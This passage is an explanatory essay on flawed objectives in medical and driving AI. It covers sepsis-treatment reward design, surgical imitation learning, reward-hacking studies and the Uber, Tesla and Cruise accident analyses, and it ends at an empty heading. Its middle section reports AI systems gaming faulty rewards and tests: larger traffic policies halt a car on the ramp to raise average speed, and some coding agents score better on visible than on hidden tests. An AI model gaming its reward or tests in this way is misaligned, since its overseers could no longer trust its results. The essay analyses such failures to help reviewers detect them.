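The AI Clinician, an experimental program that advises on sepsis treatment, has a much simpler objective. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it to maximise patients' expected survival at 90 days, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100. Every four hours the program chooses one of 25 dose combinations, made up of five dose options for intravenous fluids and five for vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned entirely from past cases.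 Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that 96,000 patient records were analysed.

Survival is closer to what patients want than most proxies. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a survival reward as simpler and less prone to misspecification than one that tracks severity scores, but learning from it takes more data because the feedback is sparse. But the system receives the same 100 points for a patient who goes home with permanent kidney damage as for one who recovers fully, and no penalty for a death on day 91. Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, observe that being alive is a good enough outcome only for the most severe conditions, and that patients' own preferences matter too.

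Many designers add intermediate rewards to give the program earlier feedback. These usually track the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail, and blood lactate levels. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, caution that such indicators capture short-term effects that may not match the final death rate.

A reviewer can test these additions on paper, as the reward in GYMIC, a sepsis simulator built from hospital records, shows. Besides a large reward or penalty at the end, it has one term that applies whenever the SOFA score stays at the same level above zero and another proportional to any change in the score. Suppose both terms are penalties, one for failing to improve and the other for getting worse. A patient whose score stays at 8 for ten intervals incurs the first penalty ten times. A patient whose score swings between 8 and 9 never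 incurs it, and the points for the rises and falls almost cancel out. The system therefore earns more reward for the unstable patient, although this calculation doesn't prove that any system has exploited the flaw.

*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward without this flaw. A model estimates the patient's probability of death, f, from the latest observations. The reward for each interval is the log-odds of death, L = log(f / (1 − f)), before treatment minus the log-odds after it. Without discounting, these rewards add up to L at the start minus L at the end, so swings in between add nothing to the total.

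But the model learned f from patients whom doctors were treating. If doctors always treat a certain condition aggressively and successfully, that condition will look safe in the records. The program could then earn points for moving a patient into it without providing the treatment that made it safe.

Other researchers judge treatments by expert opinion instead of survival. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of critical-care physicians, uses experts' quality scores for each option on a grid of treatments and counts the highest-rated option as optimal. This avoids the long wait for an outcome, but it can't identify a treatment that works better than the experts believe.

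### A wrong reward or thin data

A bad recommendation does not prove that the reward was wrong. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, rewarding only survival. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

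The cause was that the records contained no very sick patients who went untreated. Doctors treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The algorithm therefore had only bad results for treatment and no results for withholding it, so it rated withholding treatment higher.

A reviewer can tell whether the data or the reward is at fault by imagining that doctors follow the recommendation. If untreated patients died, the policy would lose 100 points for each death and score badly on its own objective, so the fault would lie in the data. If the reward were wrong, the harmful recommendation would keep scoring well however much data the designers collected.

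GYMIC had the opposite problem. Some treatments appeared only a few times in its data and always ended well, so the simulator treated them as guaranteed cures. Liventsev and colleagues call these treatments silver bullets and warn that in real life they are risky and potentially very harmful. Such perfect records can easily arise by chance. If a treatment has a 50% survival rate and three patients receive it, there is a one in eight chance that all three will survive. A program that searches thousands of combinations of patient condition and treatment will find many of these chance results, and will choose those treatments because their records look perfect.

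GYMIC's developers proposed a further penalty for strong doses. Liventsev and colleagues consider this penalty necessary given the data, but also a form of confirmation bias, because it builds the developers' views about good treatment into the simulator. The penalty also makes the reward faulty, since some patients need strong doses.

Sometimes the problem is the list of possible actions. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only when to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

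How designers summarise a patient can matter just as much. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a treatment policy from the groups. They repeated the sorting four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices, although the data, the reward and the algorithm had not changed.

### Why estimates of lives saved can mislead

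Researchers can't ethically try an unproven policy on patients, so they use old records to estimate how it would have performed. A common method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight. For each step of treatment, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. The weight is the product of these ratios. If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each step, a patient who received a different treatment even once has a weight of zero.

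In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, only 25 on average had a nonzero weight. Those patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

One version of this method seemed to rate a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were at lower risk to begin with. Another estimate, from a statistical model of the patients, implied that the learned policy would lead to much shorter stays and no deaths, compared with an actual death rate of 21%.

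Other studies plot the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommended. The curve is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap is zero, but this is weak evidence for the program because the shape mostly reflects sicker patients receiving larger doses. Gottesman and colleagues also got U-shaped curves when they replaced the program's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

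These results are about policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained themselves, not about the AI Clinician. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned the AI Clinician directly in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The AI Clinician's developers published more details of their method the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

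*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites an estimate that programs like the AI Clinician could cut deaths from about 13% to about 5%. A reviewer who sees such a large claimed benefit should check how many patients the estimate effectively rests on and whether the same method also favours doing nothing.

Gottesman and colleagues would still let researchers use old records, but they recommend restricting programs to treatments that doctors have used often enough to evaluate, and offering doctors several options instead of one. A program built this way could help doctors match the best decisions of their colleagues, but it will not discover a revolutionary treatment.

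### Copying surgeons instead of writing a reward

Designers who cannot write a good reward can train a machine to copy experts. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot, developed at Johns Hopkins University, that was trained this way for part of a gallbladder removal. It only clips and cuts the tubes attached to the gallbladder.

The system has two learned policies. The high-level policy chooses the next instruction in words, which may be the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The low-level policy turns that instruction into movement. The team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, or 17 hours of video according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. In some of them, the team deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as one that follows a missed grasp, then showed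 it how to recover.

Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training, and it completed the procedure on all eight without human help. It still made mistakes, including one in a video published with *SRT-H*, where the clip applier heads for both tubes instead of one before the high-level policy corrects it. According to Electronics360, the robot took longer than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

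Eight successes are impressive for a task this delicate, but they give little evidence about rare failures. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The gallbladders were also outside a living body, so the experiment could not test whether a patient would have bled, healed or developed an infection.

Copying removes the need to decide how many points to deduct for a torn liver. It also removes the kind of loophole found in the ligating-loop task, because the robot has no running score to collect. But similarity to a demonstration is also a proxy, and the simplest form of imitation counts a 2 mm error in empty space as much as a 2 mm error beside an artery. The recovery demonstrations add some of the emergencies that experts' recordings usually lack, but only the kinds the team thought to stage.

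Bad habits are harder to remove. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that even a treatment that ended well can include poor decisions, which strict copying can perpetuate. Their sepsis program first uses clinical rules to pick out decisions that caused immediate harm when a better option was evident. It then learns good, mixed and bad policies from the records and infers a reward function from the differences between them. They estimate that it would reduce deaths by 19.6% compared with the best rival program. That estimate comes from past records, not a trial, and the method reintroduces a learned reward that someone has to check.

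*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose imitation methods on suture following, in which the robot assists a human surgeon, and concluded that this kind of help is feasible. *Surgical WAM* (2026) is intended to learn from less data, while *SurgVIL* (2026) uses open-source surgical videos. More videos should expose a robot to more varied anatomy and technique, but a recording of an operation does not show how the patient fared afterwards, so someone still has to connect the demonstrations to outcomes.

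### A checklist for a medical objective

1. Write down which patient outcome the objective stands for, when staff will measure it, and what it omits, such as disability or the patient's own wishes.
2. For every reward the system can collect repeatedly, compare the score for holding that state until time runs out with the score for finishing the task.
3. If a safety violation ends the run, check that an early violation scores worse than a long, unsuccessful attempt.
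4. Calculate how much tissue damage the reward would trade for one success, and ask a surgeon whether that is acceptable.
5. Compare a steady patient with an unstable one, and make sure that swings in a severity score earn nothing.
6. Check that the system can choose the treatments a doctor would consider.
7. For any surprising recommendation, count the similar patients who received that treatment, and ask whether it would still score well if doctors followed it.
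8. Run the same evaluation on random treatment and on no treatment. If either looks good, do not trust the result.
9. If the system learned by imitation, find out who gave the demonstrations, how their patients fared, and which emergencies the demonstrations include.

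## Estimating how far the harm can grow

A reviewer who finds a flaw in an objective still has to estimate how much harm it could do before someone repairs it. A rough formula is

expected injuries = n × p × u × h

Here n is the number of trips or treatments before the repair, p is the chance that the flaw shows up in any one of them, u is the chance that nobody steps in, and h is the chance that an unstopped error injures someone. A more capable system can raise p because it is better at finding behaviour that the objective rewards by mistake. Giving people less opportunity to intervene raises u, and putting the same software into thousands of machines raises n. The formula counts all injuries equally, so a reviewer also has to ask which injuries would be irreversible.

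### When a more capable system does worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable systems exploit a faulty reward more. They used four simulated tasks: driving automated cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for these tasks and paired each with a true reward that they did not use in training.

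| Task and true reward | Fault in the training reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic: balance of health, economic and political costs | Health cost weighted too low | No | No |
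| | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid: points and smooth movement | Smooth movement weighted too low | No | No |
| | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin: low cost to the patient | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. They also tried three other measures. In Riverraid, longer training under the reward that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks did not have this effect. In the traffic task, letting the system choose its acceleration more precisely left the faulty reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the system better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly.

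The clearest case is a highway merge. A neural network controls a car joining from a ramp, and simulated human drivers control the cars already on the highway. The designers want short commutes but reward the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merge the car, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp and never merge it.

Stopping on the ramp scores well because it can raise the average speed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 30 and the average is 28.5. Over a kilometre, each of the 19 drivers saves about 3.7 seconds, or about 70 seconds in total. Once the passengers on the ramp have waited longer than that, the average commute is worse than if their car had merged, and it keeps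 getting worse as they wait.

The change in behaviour is abrupt, probably because a halfway point isn't useful. A car that hesitates on the ramp loses speed and still makes other drivers brake. A reviewer can therefore learn little about the full version of a system from good results with a small or early version. Pan and colleagues tried to catch the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy they trusted, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

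A proxy that usually agrees with the true reward gives little protection against gaming. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two rewards rose and fell together, but systems still gamed some of those proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) re-tested the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks and found the same. Every proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary, sensible policy, yet training on the proxy still produced gaming.

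The insulin case is harder to interpret because the larger networks may have been better for the patient's health. Every five minutes, the program looks at the last four hours of blood-sugar readings and insulin doses, then chooses a dose. It is rewarded for lowering a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks reduced this risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the patient's expected cost, reasoning that a poorer patient might choose the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Even so, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

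The loss here is financial, and whether it counts as a failure depends on what the patient wants. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reverses the roles, with cost as the proxy and healthy blood sugar as the true reward. That version is more worrying because, if the only hospital visits in the cost formula are for low blood sugar, giving too little insulin saves money on both the drug and the visits.

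Later tests on language models gave more mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests of the same software. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that gaming fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 gamed ambiguous problems at a higher rate. It could not rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks.

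Other results point the opposite way. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed its reward only 8% of the time and showed little sign of having learned how the faulty grader worked. Signs of this learning were at least six times as strong in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling model given extra reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, reports the gaming rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for the sibling, but warns against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between models.

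These findings are compatible if capability helps a system find loopholes and also helps a language model work out what its user meant. The networks in the merging and insulin tasks had only the reward to guide them. The same is true of a driving or dosing policy trained purely on reward, so it is safer to assume that more capability will make a flaw in that reward more harmful.

### Less time to step in

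*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists six risks that autonomy can introduce. The most direct is that a device may carry out an error before its user can interrupt. Another is automation bias, in which clinicians trust a machine over their own judgement even when the machine is wrong. Users who interact less with a device may also lose awareness of what it and the patient are doing. The other three risks are failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected change in the patient, direct harm such as uncontrolled bleeding or a wrong dose, and users rejecting a machine that is right.

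None of these is specification gaming, but several of them determine whether a person catches it. The person must notice the error, judge it to be wrong and act in time. Suppose a nurse notices 90% of a device's errors, is willing to overrule the device in 80% of those cases, and acts in time in half of the cases that remain. The nurse then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of errors. The other 64% get through, so u is 0.64.

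Speed matters most for devices that act continuously. A program that sets an insulin dose every five minutes makes 144 decisions in 12 hours. If the patient checks the doses morning and evening, a faulty objective can affect all 144 before anyone looks, unless an alarm goes off first.

Agler also notes that autonomous devices may be more consistent than people, reduce errors caused by fatigue, and bring specialised care to remote places. Ventilators that adjust themselves could let staff look after more patients in a pandemic. But a nurse who goes from two patients to six can give each only a third as much attention, so this benefit also raises u. One mitigation Agler suggests is human factors testing, which studies how people actually use a device. A manufacturer could use it to measure u directly, by planting errors in a simulated shift and counting how many the staff catch.

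Robotaxis have no driver to take over, but remote staff can help them, which makes their safety records harder to interpret. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that a company cannot show its car is safe without saying how much human help the car gets. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry standards.

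### Many copies of one flaw

A driver who makes two trips a day would encounter a flaw that shows up once in 20,000 trips about once in 27 years. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making 20 trips a day, completes 60,000 trips daily and would encounter the same flaw three times a day. Waymo operates at about this scale. It has roughly 3,000 vehicles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, and the trade group NetChoice reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 24 per car per day.

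The fleet is no more dangerous per trip than a single car with the same flaw. Thirty thousand human drivers making two trips a day each would, between them, also run into the same awkward situation three times a day. But human drivers vary, and if one in ten would handle it badly, there would be a mistake about every three days. Cars that share software would either all make the mistake or all avoid it.

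Shared software can also make many cars fail at the same moment. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a fictional robotaxi company that sends its fleet an update that makes the cars brake for human faces. City buses carry concert advertisements showing a singer's face, and the cars cause thousands of collisions by stopping short near the buses. That fault is in perception, but a faulty objective would spread the same way. A milder simultaneous failure happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Zipper reports that many Waymo cars froze and blocked major intersections.

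Frequent software updates also make past driving weaker evidence of safety. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should restart their count of safe miles after each major update, because a good record for the old software does not guarantee that the new software is safe. Waymo says it tests every major update on roads and in simulation before release.

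But one update can also repair the whole fleet. With three cases a day, a company that is looking can notice a pattern within a week, whereas a single driver may never see the problem twice. If the repair takes 14 days, the fleet meets the flaw 42 times. If one case in 20 causes an injury, about two injuries occur before the flaw is removed from every car. A company can also pause its service before anyone is hurt, whereas no authority could take every human driver who is bad at construction sites off the freeway overnight. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal records showed no incidents there involving Waymo cars and freeway construction.

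### Injuries that cannot be undone

Repairing a system quickly after an error protects only later passengers or patients. Whether that is good enough depends on how long staff have to reverse the error's effects. If a pump gives too much insulin, someone can often correct the overdose with sugar if they find out soon enough, so a good alarm may be an adequate safeguard. Stopping a surgical robot a second after it cuts the wrong duct does not restore the duct, so something has to block the cut before it happens.

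Delay makes this worse. Suppose a hospital network used a program like the AI Clinician, whose reward is 90-day survival, on 50 sepsis patients a day, and an update introduced a harmful flaw. If the network relied on the 90-day death rate to detect the flaw, it would treat about 4,500 patients before the first of them reached the 90-day mark. Short-term indicators might reveal the problem sooner, but as discussed in the last section, they can mislead.

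A reviewer can rank a system's actions by whether people could reverse the harm and how much time they would have to do so. A flaw that causes many bruises may be tolerable until next week's update, while one that could cause a single death may justify taking the system out of service immediately.

### The comparison with human drivers

A flaw can do more harm in these ways, but the alternative to a machine is usually a person, who also makes mistakes. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road-safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

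*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's crash rates for 11 types of crash with human benchmarks built from state mileage data and police reports. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes.

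Waymo's own researchers did this work. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the results but reports a concession that they would be more credible if they came from outside the company. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an outside study, which it has submitted to a journal. The study still relies on Waymo for its mileage data.

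The main difficulty is that companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They removed incidents that were not real crashes, were not on public roads or happened under human control, which left 736. They judged that a person might have reported 159 of these to the police, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, none on freeways, so the researchers left freeways out of the human figures too.

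| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall figure mixes cities in different proportions for people and for Waymo, but this hardly affects the result. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives about 3.8 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, and its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

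Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo has mostly driven on slower streets. Excluding freeways from the comparison partly addresses this objection, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

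Koopman points out that robotaxis spend about half their miles empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. This affects the injury figures much more than the crash figures. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Jang also found that a language model reading the companies' accounts of crashes tended to follow their framing of which vehicle hit the other. The IIHS researchers used human readers but also relied on the companies' accounts.

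The dispute over deaths is harder to settle. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, a worse rate than the US average of one death per 80 million miles. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, which was not directly responsible for either crash. The national figure also counts each death once, whereas Raifman's method would count a fatal crash with several vehicles against every fleet that had a car in it. Two crashes are also too few to support a conclusion either way, since they are consistent with anything from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, but Koopman thinks a verdict on deaths requires a billion or more.

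Teoh and colleagues caution that a vehicle with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Total harm also depends on how much people travel. If robotaxis are so pleasant that people ride more, the added crashes would offset some of the benefit, although at the IIHS rates the miles driven would have to more than triple before there were more crashes than with human drivers.

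A reviewer can use the same rates to compare the crashes caused by a shared flaw with those the fleet normally avoids, though this comparison works only for minor damage, not deaths. Waymo had 2.78 fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers. If the hypothetical fleet had the same advantage and its trips averaged 5 miles, it would cover 300,000 miles and avoid about 0.8 crashes a day. A flaw that shows up three times a day would outweigh this benefit if more than 28% of cases ended in a crash. If every case did, leaving the flaw in place for ten days would cause 30 crashes, and the fleet would need about 36 days of normal driving to avoid as many.

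Surgery has no comparable record, and the gallbladder robot's eight procedures are too few to provide one. Agler expects autonomous systems to reduce variation between operators, which would prevent some of the errors the least skilled surgeons make. It would also mean that any error left in the software could affect every hospital that uses it.

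## Judging from accidents whether the objective was at fault

After an accident, a reviewer needs to know whether the system's objective was at fault, because that determines what needs fixing. For example, if a car passes a stopped school bus because of its rules, better cameras will not solve the problem.

### Five questions

A reviewer can work through five questions in order.

1. What had the designers told the system to do? This includes priorities, limits and exceptions as well as any reward.
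2. What did the system sense, and what did it predict would happen next?
3. What did it do, and when?
4. What did people do, including drivers, remote staff and managers?
5. Would the objective have favoured the same act if the system had sensed everything correctly?

If the answer to the last question is no, the reviewer should look first at the sensors, the software that interprets them, and the people involved. If the answer is yes, the objective is at fault, either because the designers chose the behaviour and so wrote a bad rule, or because they never considered the situation and left it unspecified. To show gaming, a reviewer needs evidence that the system adopted the behaviour because it raised its score and that the designers did not intend it. Training records or a planner's scores for each option could show this, but companies seldom publish them.

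An official finding of cause does not answer the fifth question. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. It can name a distracted driver as the probable cause of a crash in which the software also followed a bad rule. A manufacturer writes its own recall report and sends it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, so the report often explains the design well but gives only the company's view of the risk.

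### Uber in Tempe: a missing goal and a rule against braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

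The car's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that type of object. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions and started again.

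| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
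| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It had a category for pedestrians but did not assign the goal of crossing the road to those who were not near a crosswalk. Even without that goal, it might have predicted her path from her movement if it had classified her as a pedestrian throughout.

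This was an unspecified case, but Uber could have foreseen it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for people crossing between junctions.

A separate rule then delayed the braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up too abruptly, the software did nothing for one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent stops for hazards that did not exist and to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when this second began. If a collision was still avoidable when the second ended, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

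In Tempe the second began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

Besides imposing the one-second delay, Uber limited how quickly braking could increase. The limit was 5 metres per second cubed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. With that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph even if it had started braking immediately. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the new limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. These rough estimates assume perfect brakes and ignore the extra fraction of a second she would have had to move clear.

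NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms. It objected that Uber combined the delay with a system that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and had also removed other protections. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, assuming ideal sensors and trying 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

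People also made mistakes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up only 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The woman the car hit had also crossed unlawfully in front of it, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

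The fifth question has different answers for different parts of the software. With perfect sensing, the car would probably have predicted the woman's path and slowed down in time. But the braking rule would have been just as harmful if a child had run out from behind a van, because even perfect sensors would have detected the child late.

In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But that version classified objects better, could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing, and had no braking delay, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most. Uber's engineers had designed the original delay, and nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that the car had learned to delay braking for a higher score.

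### Tesla: a rule that worked as written

Tesla's rolling-stop feature, recalled in early 2022, is much easier to classify because the software did what its engineers intended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla wrote, lists seven conditions for rolling through an all-way stop. They include a driver who has enabled the feature, low speed, no relevant traffic or pedestrians, sufficient visibility, and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction.

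Perfect sensing would only have helped the car recognise when the seven conditions applied. It would not have stopped the behaviour, so the objective itself permitted an illegal act.

Tesla knew of no collisions in the 15 months after the feature first appeared in October 2020, and it could argue that the conditions kept the risk small. But the lack of known collisions is weak evidence about rare cases, such as a cyclist whom the cameras miss. A full stop gives the car more time to detect the cyclist, and the feature removed that time to save a few seconds. Tesla decided on the recall the day after its second meeting with NHTSA about rolling stops. It disabled the feature with a remote update.

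### Cruise: the wrong response to a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and, according to Fortune (2024), dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises an analysis of the sequence by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Before the first collision, the Cruise car correctly tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. After the Cruise car also hit her, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

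Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors behind that decision. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. CarExpert reports that a mapping error made the car register that it was not in the outermost lane, when it already was. The mapping error was not the leading cause of the accident.

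With perfect sensing, the car would have made an emergency stop, so the dragging was mainly the result of a sensing error. But the specification may also have had a gap. A car that has just hit a person and does not know where the person is should probably stay still, whichever side the impact was on. The rule for side impacts evidently let the car move without first locating the person. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, because the old version could pull over when it should have stayed still.

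These conclusions rest on an investigation that Cruise paid for. Koopman (2024) notes that the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. A separate report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel covers Cruise's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that the firm represented Cruise and GM, and that it wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions.

Cruise's incomplete reporting could have misled anyone judging the car. Staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event in meetings with officials. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that connection problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and that Cruise staff did not mention it aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence establishing that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. An official who knew only about the first impact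 would have concluded that the car had stopped properly after a collision it could not have predicted, and would have had no reason to examine the rule for pulling over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle a case before the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal with the Justice Department, in which it admitted submitting a false report. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for Cruise's reporting, not for the design of the car.

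### Waymo and school buses: one violation, different causes

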